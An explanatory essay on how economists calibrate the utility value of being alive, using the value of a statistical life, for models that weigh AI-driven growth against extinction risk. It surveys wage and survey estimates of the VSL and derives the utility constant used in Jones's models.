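# The Value of Being Alive in Economic Models of AI Extinction Risk: Calibrating Utility with the Value of a Statistical Life

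## Why a model of extinction needs a utility level for being alive

Economic models of AI extinction risk weigh the higher living standards that advanced AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) used a simple model in which AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time probability of killing everyone. He asked how high that probability could be before a society should reject AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) took AI's arrival as given and asked how much of its income a society should spend on making it safer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked what probability of extinction a hypothetical benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much she would pay to eliminate the risk.

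To weigh extra income against extra deaths on one scale, an economist must first decide how good it is to be alive compared with being dead. Economists usually do this by adding a constant to the formula for wellbeing. They choose the constant so that the model reproduces what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying, which economists express as the "value of a statistical life". The constant is a technicality in most of economics, but it matters when a model has to compare income with deaths.

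### Flow utility, curvature and discounting

Consumption is the monetary value of the goods and services a person uses in a year. Jones put it at around $40,000 for the average American in his 2023 paper. Flow utility, written u(c), is the wellbeing in a year of life with consumption c. Utility has no natural unit, so a flow utility of 6 has meaning only when compared with something else.

The models here nearly all use the same formula:

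u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The curvature, γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of one more dollar to her when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. Economists call the formula CRRA utility, for "constant relative risk aversion", because a person with this utility is equally wary of gambling a given share of her consumption, such as a tenth, whether she is rich or poor. The symbol ū is the utility constant.

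To see the curvature at work, set γ = 2, leave ū out for the moment, and count consumption in tens of thousands of dollars. The formula shrinks to −1/c. A person who goes from $10,000 to $20,000 moves from −1 to −0.5 and gains half a unit of utility. A person who goes from $90,000 to $100,000 moves from −0.111 to −0.100 and gains about 0.011. The same $10,000 does roughly 45 times as much for the poorer of the two. (The negative numbers are harmless so far. They stop being harmless below.)

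Finally, most models discount future wellbeing, giving it less weight the further away it is. Economists write the yearly discount rate as ρ. If ρ is 1%, a year of life seventy years from now counts about half as much as a year of life now.

### A constant that matters only when lives change length

Suppose a woman has $100,000 to spread over this year and next. Adding 10 to her flow utility in both years raises her two-year total by 20 however she splits the money, so the best split doesn't change. The extra 10 doesn't affect her choice between apples and pears, or between a safe bond and a risky share, either. An economist who watched her shop and save for decades couldn't tell whether the 10 was there.

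Now let the choice change how many years she gets. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, wrote down the simplest case (this is the same Jones, with Robert Hall). A person faces the same risk of death every year, consumes the same amount every year and doesn't discount the future. Her expected lifetime utility is then

lifetime utility = x · u(c),

where x is the number of years she can expect to live. Add a constant k to u(c) and the total rises by k · x. Since x is now one of the things she chooses, the constant no longer washes out.

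Ana and Bea are two hypothetical people who each consume $40,000 a year, which we set equal to 1, and have 40 years to live. Their utility functions both have a curvature of 2. Ana's flow utility from consumption c is 2 − 1/c and Bea's is 7 − 1/c, so a year at present consumption is worth 1 to Ana and 6 to Bea. Jones arrived at the constant 7 for the United States with this curvature. At every level of consumption, an extra dollar is worth as much to Ana as to Bea, so they save the same amounts, buy the same home insurance and turn down the same bets. A doctor offers each of them a treatment that adds four years of life but costs $8,000 a year for the rest of their lives, which would reduce consumption to 0.8.

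| | Ana: u = 2 − 1/c | Bea: u = 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime utility without the treatment | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 × 6 = 240 |
| Lifetime utility with the treatment | 44 × 0.75 = 33 | 44 × 5.75 = 253 |
| Most she would pay per year for it | about $3,300 | about $14,100 |

Ana says no and Bea says yes. Nothing separates them except a constant that no record of their shopping or saving could have revealed.

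Hall and Jones credit this point to Sherwin Rosen. In *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, Rosen (1988) studied what people should be willing to pay to avoid risks at different ages. He found that the answer depends on one ratio, the elasticity of utility, which is the percentage by which flow utility rises when consumption rises by one percent. When the elasticity is low, a person already has most of what makes a year worth having and gains little from spending a bit more, so they will give up a lot of spending for more years. Ana's elasticity at present consumption is 1 and Bea's is one sixth. Jones uses the inverse of this ratio, v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. This gives the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, which is 1 for Ana and 6 for Bea.

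In Rosen's basic model, people would pay for a slightly longer life only if their elasticity were below 1. They live off a fixed fortune, so each added year leaves less money for the others, and someone with Ana's elasticity would pay nothing for it. Ana pays $3,300 in the table only because she keeps receiving income in the extra years. When Rosen added earnings to the model, a worker could have an elasticity above 1 and still pay to stay alive.

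### Why death can sit at zero

Everything above assumes that being dead has a utility of zero. This assumption involves no philosophical commitment.

Rosen's argument takes two lines. Let a person survive with probability p. If she lives, she gets a utility of a(c); if she dies, she gets some fixed number M, which may be positive, negative or zero. Her expected utility is

p · a(c) + (1 − p) · M.

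Subtracting M from the utility of both states eliminates the second term and leaves p · [a(c) − M]. The ranking of gambles doesn't change, so we can define u(c) as a(c) − M and set the utility of death to zero. Jones calls this "a free normalization" and adds that any other value would have worked.

Adding a constant to utility leaves choices unchanged only if it is added to both life and death. Suppose life has a utility of 106 and death 100. A drug that raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99% adds 0.09 × 6 = 0.54 to expected utility. It adds the same amount if life is 6 and death is 0. But if life stays at 106 and death rises to 103, the drug adds only 0.27. Only the gap between the two utilities matters, and when death is set to zero, that gap is u(c), which includes ū. An economist who chooses ū is therefore making a substantive claim about how much better it is to live than to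 die.

Rosen wrote the model for a person without heirs or altruism, which lets M be a fixed number. For a parent, how bad it is to die depends on what happens to the children afterwards. Rosen noted that the standard treatment of bequests lowers the value of one's own survival, since a person who leaves a fortune lives on, in a sense, through her descendants. He thought that treatment was flawed and left bequests out. This restriction matters little for most uses of the model, but it matters for extinction because no descendants would be left to inherit.

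### What goes wrong without the constant

The second term of the formula, c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), is negative at every level of consumption when γ is above 1, because the numerator is positive and the denominator is negative. With γ = 2 and consumption measured in units of $40,000, the term is −1 for the average American, −0.1 for someone who spends $400,000 a year, and −0.001 for someone who spends $40 million. The term approaches zero as consumption rises but never reaches it.

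If the utility of death is set to zero and the constant ū is left out, every life is worse than death, even a multimillionaire's. A long life is worse than a short one because it contains more years of negative utility. A planner with this utility function would count human extinction as a benefit of AI. This conclusion is an artifact of using a standard formula in a setting it wasn't designed for, and adding a large enough positive ū corrects it.

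The constant ū also sets an upper limit on flow utility, because the consumption term can never rise above zero. Bea has 6 units of flow utility now, and unlimited wealth would bring her to 7. This limit matters a good deal for AI. Jones models a technological "singularity" as infinite consumption and concludes that even this is worth only a finite amount when γ is above 1.

When γ equals 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, which depends on the unit of account. For an American who consumes $40,000, log consumption is 10.6 if measured in dollars and 0 if measured in units of $40,000. Without a constant to offset this difference, the choice of unit determines whether the model counts her life as worth living.

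An economist can leave out ū only when γ is below 1. The consumption term is then positive for anyone who consumes anything, so life always has higher utility than death. According to Hall and Jones, many earlier papers on the value of longevity left out the constant and therefore had to keep γ between 0 and 1 in their numerical work.

Without a constant in the utility function, the value of a year of life is always 1/(1−γ) times a year's consumption, for rich and poor alike, where γ is the curvature of utility. A γ of 0.5 makes the multiple 2. To get to 6, the multiple Jones uses for the United States, γ has to be five sixths. The same parameter then determines both how quickly a person tires of extra spending and how glad she is to be alive, though the two have little to do with each other. The older papers' range for γ was also wrong, if Hall and Jones read the evidence correctly. Citing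 research on saving, asset prices and labour supply, they concluded that a γ of about 2 is reasonable, which is well outside the range those papers could use.

They kept the standard formula for the worth of an extra dollar and added a constant, b, to set the level of utility. They chose b to match an estimate of the value of a statistical life. Jones applied the same method to AI and renamed the constant ū.

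### When the death is everyone's

Ordinary growth models don't need a utility level for being alive. If the same people are alive in every scenario, the constant ū adds the same amount to each and cancels when the scenarios are compared. A model of extinction compares a future with people to one without them, so ū is added to only one side and doesn't cancel.

In Jones's simplest set-up, a population of N people consumes a constant amount for ever, so total discounted utility is N · u(c)/ρ if humanity survives and zero if it doesn't. Population and the discount rate scale every option equally, so they don't affect the comparison, but the constant ū in u(c) does. Suppose an AI would make consumption unlimited overnight, and the alternative is to stay at today's level for ever. In a world of Anas, flow utility would rise from 1 to its ceiling of 2, and a planner would accept any probability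 of extinction up to 50%. In a world of Beas, it would rise from 6 to 7, and the planner would accept at most one in seven, about 14%. The two worlds have the same income and the same curvature, so the difference between these limits comes entirely from ū. The percentages themselves are crude, and they fall if consumption would have kept growing without AI.

Spending on safety depends on the constant ū in much the same way. In Jones's 2025 model, if AI kills everyone, each person loses the discounted sum of her flow utility over the years she would otherwise have lived. Each year's utility includes ū, so a higher ū makes more spending on safety worthwhile.

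Rosen had already ruled out estimating M from data on spending and working hours. The conditions that describe how people spread their spending over time, or how many hours they work, don't contain M, so these data can't determine the gap in utility between life and death. He turned instead to the extra pay that workers get in dangerous jobs. Most later calibrations also rest on choices in which people accept a small risk of death or pay to avoid one. The obvious alternative is to ask people directly how good their lives are. Both kinds of evidence come from individuals thinking about their own lives, mostly in rich countries and mostly about very small risks. The remaining questions are whether such data can determine the constant, and how much the constant affects the acceptable risk of everyone dying and the amount worth spending to reduce that risk.

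## What the value of a statistical life measures and how large it is

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, or VSL. For one person, the VSL is her payment divided by the reduction in her risk: $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million.

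The name causes a lot of confusion. The people in the group aren't setting a price on their own lives, and nobody knows which of the 10,000 would have died. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a public guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that the VSL doesn't estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency has proposed the term "value of mortality risk" instead, with the figure quoted in dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. On that scale $10 million becomes $10, which sounds less like the price of a life.

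### A rate of exchange between money and survival

An economist who knew their VSLs could tell Ana from Bea, though their shopping and saving look identical.

Take a person who survives this year with probability p. Write V for the utility of the rest of her life if she survives, this year included. Death counts as zero, so her expected utility is p · V. A small rise in her chance of survival, Δp, adds V · Δp. Each unit of this year's consumption that she pays for it costs her p · u′(c), since she misses the money only if she lives. The most she will pay is the amount at which the cost equals the gain, and her payment per unit of survival is then

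VSL = V / (p · u′(c)).

Economists call this a marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which someone would trade a small amount of one thing for a small amount of another. In an ordinary year, p is so close to 1 that it has almost no effect.

V is 40 for Ana and 240 for Bea, and one more unit of consumption, or $40,000, is worth 1 to each of them at the margin. Ana's VSL is therefore 40 × $40,000, or $1.6 million, and Bea's is $9.6 million. To remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, Ana would pay about $160 this year and Bea about $940. (Bea's payment falls a little short of $960 because each dollar she gives up hurts slightly more than the last.)

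The utility constant, ū, is part of V, so we can learn about it from the VSL. The VSL also depends on u′(c). Richer people miss a dollar less, so they pay more for the same safety. To find out whether real people are more like Ana or Bea, economists either observe how they trade money against risk or ask them how they would.

### Wage premiums for dangerous work

Most estimates come from the labour market. If roofers know that roofing is dangerous and could work elsewhere, employers have to pay them extra to climb the ladder. The difficulty is to separate this premium from everything else that affects pay. Economists do it with a "hedonic wage" regression, which compares the wages of many workers in jobs of differing danger. The standard equation, as Viscusi (2018), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, gives it, is

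wage = β₀ + β₁ × fatality rate + β₂ × other characteristics + error.

The wage is hourly, and the fatality rate is the yearly death rate for the worker's job. The other characteristics describe the worker, the job and the region. The coefficient β₁ is the extra pay that goes with extra risk when those characteristics are the same.

Suppose β₁ is 5 cents an hour for each additional death per 100,000 workers. A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year, so she earns an extra $100 a year for bearing a 1-in-100,000 risk, which makes her VSL $10 million. Most studies use the logarithm of the wage instead, because it fits the data better. The coefficient is then a proportion, which the economist multiplies by the average wage. A premium of 0.2% on a wage of $25 gives the same 5 cents.

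The estimate therefore depends on a few cents an hour, and several things can change that amount. Deadly jobs are often also noisy, dirty and likely to cause nonfatal injuries. If the equation omits these features, β₁ includes the pay that compensates for them and the VSL comes out too high. Only 39% of the estimates in Viscusi's full dataset come from equations that include nonfatal injuries. Insurance can lower the estimate, because a worker whose family will receive compensation if she dies may accept a smaller wage premium. About half of the estimates take workers' compensation into account.

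Differences in ability are harder to deal with. Workers who can earn high wages may accept somewhat lower pay for a safer job. High pay then goes with low risk across workers, which hides some of the wage premium for risk and lowers the estimated VSL. Errors in the fatality rate also tend to lower the estimate. For example, assigning the logging industry's death rate to an accountant at a logging firm treats safe work as dangerous, which makes the link between risk and pay look weaker than it is. The Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a US government count of deaths at work, has improved the risk data, and studies that use it tend to find higher values.

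One way around the problem of ability is to follow the same workers over time and see how their pay changes as their risk changes. This removes the effect of anything fixed about a worker, such as talent or nerve. Thomas Kniesner, Viscusi and two co-authors did this with a long-running panel of American workers and got VSLs of roughly $4 million to $10 million. Accounting for fixed differences between workers affected their results more than which statistical technique they used to do it.

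A smaller group of studies looks at what people buy or do to protect themselves, such as safer cars, seat belts, bicycle helmets and new smoke detector batteries. These are real decisions too, but Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, points out that researchers have to guess an important part of the data. There are no records, as there are for wages, of how long drivers take to fasten a seat belt or how much they mind doing it. Most reviews of the evidence leave these studies out.

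### Asking people directly

The alternative is a "stated-preference" survey. In one type, contingent valuation, the researcher describes one scenario, such as a safety programme that would cut the respondent's yearly risk of death from 4 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and asks what she would pay for it. In a choice experiment, the respondent chooses between several options with different risks and costs, and the researcher uses her choices to estimate how much she would pay for a given reduction in risk.

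Surveys can cover retired people, who earn no wages, and the kind of risk a policy would reduce. Banzhaf adds that surveys avoid complications peculiar to jobs, such as life insurance through an employer. Their weakness is that people don't always do what they say they would.

A less obvious but more serious problem for the VSL is that survey respondents often offer too little extra for a larger cut in risk. The payment for a small cut should be nearly proportional to its size. Bea, for example, would pay $940 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk and about $1,830 to remove a risk twice as large. Suppose survey respondents instead offer $500 for the smaller cut and $600 for the larger one. The same respondents' answers then imply a VSL of $5 million in the first case and $3 million in the second, so a researcher could raise the estimated VSL by asking about a smaller risk.

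Perhaps people hear "a small risk" in both cases and name a sum that seems reasonable for safety in general. Researchers try to help with diagrams and practice questions, and some give less weight to respondents who fail a test of their understanding of probability. But where the answers barely change with the size of the risk, dividing them by that size doesn't reveal a stable preference.

### How large the estimates are

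Viscusi collected 1,025 estimates from 68 labour-market studies. Their average is $12.0 million in 2015 dollars, with a standard deviation of $16.0 million, so the estimates vary widely. The average may also be biased if researchers don't submit weak results or journals reject them.

The correction for this uses each estimate's standard error, which measures how imprecise it is. Imprecise estimates should scatter widely on both sides of the true value, and some should be negative. If authors and editors discard the low ones, the imprecise estimates that are published will be too high on average, while the precise ones will be about right. Researchers can therefore measure how the reported VSL rises with the standard error and extrapolate to the value a perfectly precise study would give.

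The result depends heavily on which estimates are included. With all 1,025 estimates, Viscusi's corrected average is $8.1 million, or $11.4 million for studies that use the census of workplace deaths. With only the "best" estimate from each study, it is $3.5 million, or $4.4 million with the census data. An earlier correction by other economists, based on the best estimates from 39 studies, gave only $1.1 million, which would make the value of a statistical life for Americans lower than Ana's.

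Viscusi blames the selection of "best" estimates. An author who must choose one of fifteen estimates may favour one close to past findings, perhaps including the referees' own. He concludes that the full set of estimates is the better guide and that US agencies are right to rely on the literature. The argument is plausible, but authors also have good reasons to prefer some of their estimates, and forty variants from one study don't provide forty times as much information as a single estimate. The gap between $3.5 million and $8.1 million is better treated as uncertainty about the VSL than as a mistake that the larger dataset has fixed.

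Economists have reviewed the VSL literature so often that, as Banzhaf found, choosing a review has become as awkward as choosing a study. He compares the reviews' figures in 2019 dollars. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The value of a statistical life*, reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries, and their average for the United States is $9.1 million. Mrozek and Taylor used American wage studies from much the same period. They estimated what each study would have found had it followed good practice, and also adjusted for how finely each one separated industries. They got $3.7 million with one source of risk data and $6.5 million with another.

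A third review, by Kochi and colleagues, gave $8.0 million, but it had dropped every negative estimate. Banzhaf objects that imprecise studies err in both directions, so some can produce negative estimates even though a negative true VSL would be absurd. After he allowed for the missing negative estimates and made some smaller changes, the figure fell to between $5.3 million and $5.8 million.

He then combined the reviews by giving each a weight. A computer repeatedly picked a review at random according to the weights and drew a value from its range, until the draws formed a smooth distribution. The central value is $8.0 million, and 90% of the distribution lies between $2.4 million and $14.0 million. He acknowledges that the weights are his own judgement, and the reviews are not independent because they overlap in the studies they cover. Still, this distribution is probably the fairest summary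 of the American evidence. The bottom of the range is not far above Ana's $1.6 million, and the top is well above Bea's $9.6 million.

### The figures governments use

US agencies choose their own VSLs. The White House budget office's 2003 guidance noted that studies had found VSLs from $1 million to $10 million. It didn't recommend a particular figure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The current values for the Department of Transportation (DOT) come from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose online table now runs to 2025. Those for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) come from Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*.

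| Agency | Central VSL | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| DOT | $14.2 million (base year 2025) | Nine wage studies |
| HHS | $14.1 million for 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million (2025 dollars) | Six wage studies and three surveys |
| EPA | $7.4 million in 2006 dollars | 21 wage studies and five surveys, the latest from 1991 |

The EPA's figure is about $11.7 million after adjusting for inflation since 2006. Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* takes this value from the New York Times. In 2016, the agency tried to replace its old evidence with 18 newer studies. Banzhaf reports that its scientific advisers asked for substantial changes and that the agency never adopted the update.

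The DOT's value was $9.1 million for 2012, so it has risen by more than half. The increase comes from adjustments for prices and real incomes, not from new evidence that Americans value their lives more, and the department still uses the method it settled in 2013. HHS similarly starts from a central figure of $9.0 million in 2013 and adjusts it for inflation and earnings growth. Anyone who calibrates a model with a VSL of $14 million therefore has to pair it with consumption from the same year. Pairing it with an older consumption figure would overstate the value of life relative to consumption, because the VSL would include a decade of inflation that the consumption figure doesn't.

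Other countries use much lower values. Britain's official figure is roughly £2 million, under $3 million at recent exchange rates, and is based on surveys rather than wages. British incomes are lower than American ones, but by much less than a factor of five, so much of the gap must come from method. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, project that the global average VSL will rise by about 160% to 9.77 million international dollars by 2100, which implies a starting point of about 3.8 million. (International dollars adjust for differences in prices between countries.) They list their reliance on extrapolated values as a limitation. There is little direct evidence from outside rich countries, and more than half of the labour-market estimates in an international dataset used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are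 from the United States (518 of 953).

In its January 2026 analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, which had made up most of the measured benefits of many air rules. It argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It said it would keep counting tons of emissions and might return to dollar values once it had more confidence in its models.

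Critics accused the EPA of valuing human life at zero. Viscusi, who had helped to develop the government's method decades earlier, predicted a "devastating impact on environmental regulations" in a news story carried by Salem Interactive Media. According to *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul our air* (2026), an opinion piece in Mother Jones, the EPA had by August extended the practice to other rules and to pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, and had stopped estimating the number of lives saved. The legal effect is narrower than the headlines suggested because, as Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains, the requirement to compare costs with benefits comes mainly from presidential orders, while the Clean Air Act requires the agency to set many standards on other grounds.

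The episode changes very little for calibrating a utility function. The EPA listed "mortality valuation" among its uncertainties, but most of the others concern how many people a given amount of pollution kills, which does not affect what people will pay to avoid a known risk. The agency offered no new estimate of the VSL, and its public guide, last updated on 26 January, still gives $7.4 million as the default. The DOT and HHS both issued figures above $14 million in March.

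A smaller agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, also reversed a policy. In 2024 it decided to value a child's life at twice an adult's, but it withdrew that policy on 24 February 2026. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* attributes the withdrawal to fear that courts would strike down safety rules that relied on the doubled value.

### Can pay for dangerous jobs calibrate a model of extinction?

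Workers may not know the risks they run. The regression uses recorded death rates, but workers act on the risks they perceive. Suppose a job adds a 1-in-10,000 risk of death and pays an extra $1,000, but workers think the added risk is 2 in 10,000. Their VSL is $1,000 divided by the perceived risk, or $5 million, while the regression divides by the recorded risk and gives $10 million. If workers underestimate the risk, the regression's estimate is too low.

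If workers overestimate the risk of every job by the same amount, β₁ is unaffected, because it depends only on the differences in risk between jobs. Surveys partly avoid the problem of misjudged risk because the researcher states the risk. But a respondent who would pay about the same for a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 as for one of 2 in 10,000 hasn't properly understood the numbers. Misjudged risk therefore remains a problem, and a modeller should try several VSLs to see whether her conclusion holds.

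Another worry is that the people who mind danger least will take the riskiest jobs, and for a smaller premium than most people would want. The estimated VSL would then be too low for the typical person, and a calibration based on it would understate how bad extinction is. But wage studies usually sample a wide range of jobs, and only about one in six of Viscusi's estimates comes from a sample limited to blue-collar workers. Studies that follow the same workers over time also remove the effect of any fixed taste for danger, though their estimates still depend mostly on workers whose risk changes.

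Neither reply addresses people without jobs. Wage data include no children and few very old people, and in Viscusi's set a third of the estimates come from samples of only men, while 6% come from samples of only women. Surveys can supply some of the missing data for old people. How the VSL varies with age matters when a model converts it into a value per year.

Wage studies also cover only one kind of death, from workplace accidents. Banzhaf cites evidence that Japanese households would pay more to avoid a risk from nuclear power than an equal risk from fossil fuels, which suggests that people will pay extra to avoid risks they dread. According to the EPA's guide, many people will also pay more to reduce a risk when doing so protects others as well as themselves. People would presumably find an AI catastrophe especially dreadful, and it would kill everyone else too. Both points suggest that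 a VSL from workplace accidents is too low for valuing extinction risk, though Banzhaf thinks the evidence is still too limited to support an adjustment for the type of risk.

The strongest objection to using the VSL for AI risk is that the risks are much larger than those it is normally applied to. Mrozek and Taylor recommended evaluating the VSL at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and the EPA says its rules cut risks by at most about 1 in 1,000. Models of AI risk deal with probabilities of 1%, 10% or more. Jones shows that simple multiplication, at $10 million per life, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head. Most people couldn't pay that out of a year's income, and each further dollar of consumption they gave up would hurt more than the last.

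The models don't need to multiply the value of a statistical life by a large risk. They use the small-risk data only to choose ū, then use the whole utility function to calculate what a person would give up to avoid a large risk. For Bea, multiplication gives $96,000 to avoid a 1% risk this year, while her utility function gives about $28,000, which is at least within her budget. But no one has observed workers accepting a 1% yearly risk of death for a wage, so extrapolating from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 depends on the assumed shape of the utility function, especially its curvature.

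## Solving for the constant in the utility function

The VSL covers all the years a person has left, while ū is a constant in the utility of a single year. Jones therefore divides a VSL of about $10 million by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. He then divides that amount by yearly consumption and chooses ū so that the utility function gives the same ratio.

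### From utility to a multiple of consumption

Suppose a year of life gives a woman 600 units of utility. She consumes $40,000 a year, and one more dollar would give her another 0.0025 units. Dividing 600 by 0.0025 converts her year into dollars: it is worth $240,000 to her, if we count every dollar at what her last one is worth. Dividing again by her consumption gives 6. This is the multiple that came to 1 for Ana and 6 for Bea, and we can call it the life-year ratio:

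v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c).

Each division removes an arbitrary choice of units. If we doubled all the utility numbers, her year would be worth 1,200 units and another dollar 0.005 units, so her year would still be worth $240,000. If we counted her money in cents, the value of her year and her consumption would both be a hundred times larger, and their ratio would still be 6.

The formula assumes that she spends what she earns. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, allowed for saving when they estimated what Americans had gained from living longer over the twentieth century. In their version, a year is worth u(c)/u′(c) plus that year's income minus that year's consumption. Someone who earns $60,000 and spends $50,000 sets aside $10,000 for other years of her life, which adds $10,000 to the value of this year. Jones's model has no saving, so the extra terms cancel.

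For CRRA utility, one more unit of consumption adds u′(c) = c^(−γ), so u′(c)c = c^(1−γ). Dividing both parts of the utility function by this gives

v(c) = [ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)] / c^(1−γ) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ).

When γ = 1, u′(c) is 1/c, so u′(c)c is always 1 and the ratio equals flow utility, v(c) = ū + log c.

### The constant at three curvatures

Jones's $250,000 divided by consumption of $40,000 is 6.25, which he rounds to 6. He measures consumption in units of today's American average, so c = 1. Every power of 1 is 1, so the formula for γ above 1 shrinks to 6 = ū + 1/(1−γ), which rearranges to

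ū = 6 + 1/(γ−1).

With log utility, ū is simply 6, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

| Curvature | Constant ū | Flow utility | Check at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 6 | 6 + log c | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| γ = 2 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 7 − 1/c | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| γ = 3 | 6 + ½ = 6.5 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5 − 0.5 = 6 |

At c = 1, marginal utility is 1 in all three cases, so flow utility equals the life-year ratio we started from, which is 6, in every row. The row for γ = 2 is Bea's utility function. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that explains and extends Jones's model, has the same constants of 7 and 6.5.

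Any error in the ratio changes the constant by the same amount. Without the rounding, each ū would be 0.25 higher. The uncertainty about the VSL matters much more. Banzhaf's 90% range for the American VSL runs from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. Spread over 40 years and divided by $40,000, those values give ratios of 1.5 and 8.75 (ignoring a few years of inflation). With γ = 2, the constant could be anywhere from 2.5 to 9.75.

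### Why a year can be worth more than a year's spending

Like the VSL, the $250,000 is a rate of exchange for small changes, so nobody has to be able to pay it out of a year's income. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025), a paper on economic growth that Jones wrote with three co-authors, uses the same ratio and expresses it in percentages. Its ratio for the United States is nearly 5, so an American would need nearly 5% more consumption to accept a life 1% shorter. With a ratio of 6, the increase would have to be about 6%.

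The ratio is above 1 because most of what a person buys is worth more to her than it costs. Economists call the difference "consumer surplus". Her first dollars buy food and shelter, while the last one might go toward a slightly better restaurant meal. If we value all $40,000 at what the last dollar is worth to her, we miss the surplus on the earlier ones.

Bea's utility function shows how large that surplus can be. Her flow utility is zero at about $5,700 a year, one seventh of her current consumption of $40,000. Raising her consumption from there to $10,000 adds 3 units of utility, going from $10,000 to $20,000 adds 2, and going from $20,000 to $40,000 adds 1. A year at her current consumption is therefore worth 6 units, of which the last $20,000 of spending provides 1.

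If utility were linear, with u(c) = c and no constant, every dollar spent would add the same utility. Then u′(c) would be 1 and v(c) would be c/c = 1, so a year of life would be worth exactly what the person spent in it, with no surplus.

A ratio of 6 can also arise without any surplus. A third person, Cleo, has utility 5 + c. An extra dollar is worth the same to her however rich she is, so she gets no surplus on her early spending. Her ratio at today's consumption is still 6, because she gets 5 units a year from things that don't depend on money, such as friends or sunshine. Bea and Cleo would pay the same for a very small cut in their risk of death, but if consumption rose tenfold, Bea's flow utility would go from 6 to 6.9 and Cleo's from 6 to 15. Few economists would defend Cleo's utility function as a description of real people, but their reason is evidence about saving and attitudes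 to risk, since the $250,000 is consistent with her utility function as well as Bea's.

The calibration also assumes that all years of life are worth the same. What people pay for safety reflects how much they value a small extension of a life already under way, but an extinction model applies that value to everything that would be lost. Adhami and colleagues also apply it to births. They assume that someone who wants 5% more consumption to accept a 1% shorter life would also want 5% more to accept a 1% chance of never having been born. They acknowledge that an added year could be worth more than the average year, because experiences and relationships build up with age, or less, because health declines. Treating the two as equal is a reasonable starting point, but wage data don't test that assumption.

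### How much room is left above today's utility

When γ is above 1, ū is an upper bound on flow utility, and the calibration determines how far below it Americans are now. At c = 1, flow utility is ū − 1/(γ−1), so the gap is 1/(γ−1), which is one unit when γ = 2 and half a unit when γ = 3.

The size of the gap depends only on the curvature, but the VSL determines how large it is relative to the flow utility people already have. With γ = 2, unlimited consumption would add one unit of flow utility. That is a gain of 67% if the ratio is 1.5, 17% if it is 6, and 11% if it is 8.75. A high VSL therefore makes the gain from future riches small relative to the value of the life people would be risking.

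If γ is 3 and the ratio is 6, consumption growth can raise flow utility by at most 8%. With log utility the gain has no limit, but consumption has to grow about 400-fold to double flow utility from 6 to 12.

### Why the constant means nothing on its own

A larger constant does not necessarily mean a higher value of life. In Jones's calibration, constants of 6 and 7 both describe people who value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. The constant is ū = v + 1/(γ−1), where v is the value of life and 1/(γ−1) only cancels the negative number that the consumption term produces at c = 1.

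The part of the constant that cancels at today's consumption can be large. Jones uses γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility in some of his calculations, which makes the constant 6 + 100 = 106 and the utility function 106 − 100c^(−0.01). At twice today's consumption, this function gives 6.691, while 6 + log c gives 6.693. The two functions are nearly identical even though their constants are 106 and 6.

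Hall and Jones met the same problem in their work on health spending. They matched a VSL of $3 million with four different curvatures and got these constants:

| Curvature γ | Constant that matches a $3 million VSL |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 131.87 |
| 1.5 | 30.53 |
| 2 | 26.00 |
| 2.5 | 22.12 |

When they held γ at 2 and raised the VSL to $4 million and then $5 million, the constant rose to 34.35 and then 42.70, an increase of 8.35 for each extra million dollars. The constant therefore rises with the value of life as long as nothing else changes. But their model divides time into five-year periods and discounts the future, so their constant of 26 can't be compared with Jones's 7, even though γ is 2 in both.

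The unit of consumption matters too. Here are the constants for a person who consumes $40,000 and values a year at six times that amount:

| Unit of consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| $10,000 | 4.61 | 1.75 | 0.41 |
| $1 | −4.60 | 0.000175 | 0.000000004 |

Every entry in a column describes the same preferences. The −4.60 only brings the logarithm of 40,000 down to 6; it doesn't mean that life is bad. Anyone who copies a value of ū from one paper into another therefore also has to copy γ and the unit of consumption. It is safer to copy the life-year ratio and solve for ū again.

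### One observed point and an assumed curve

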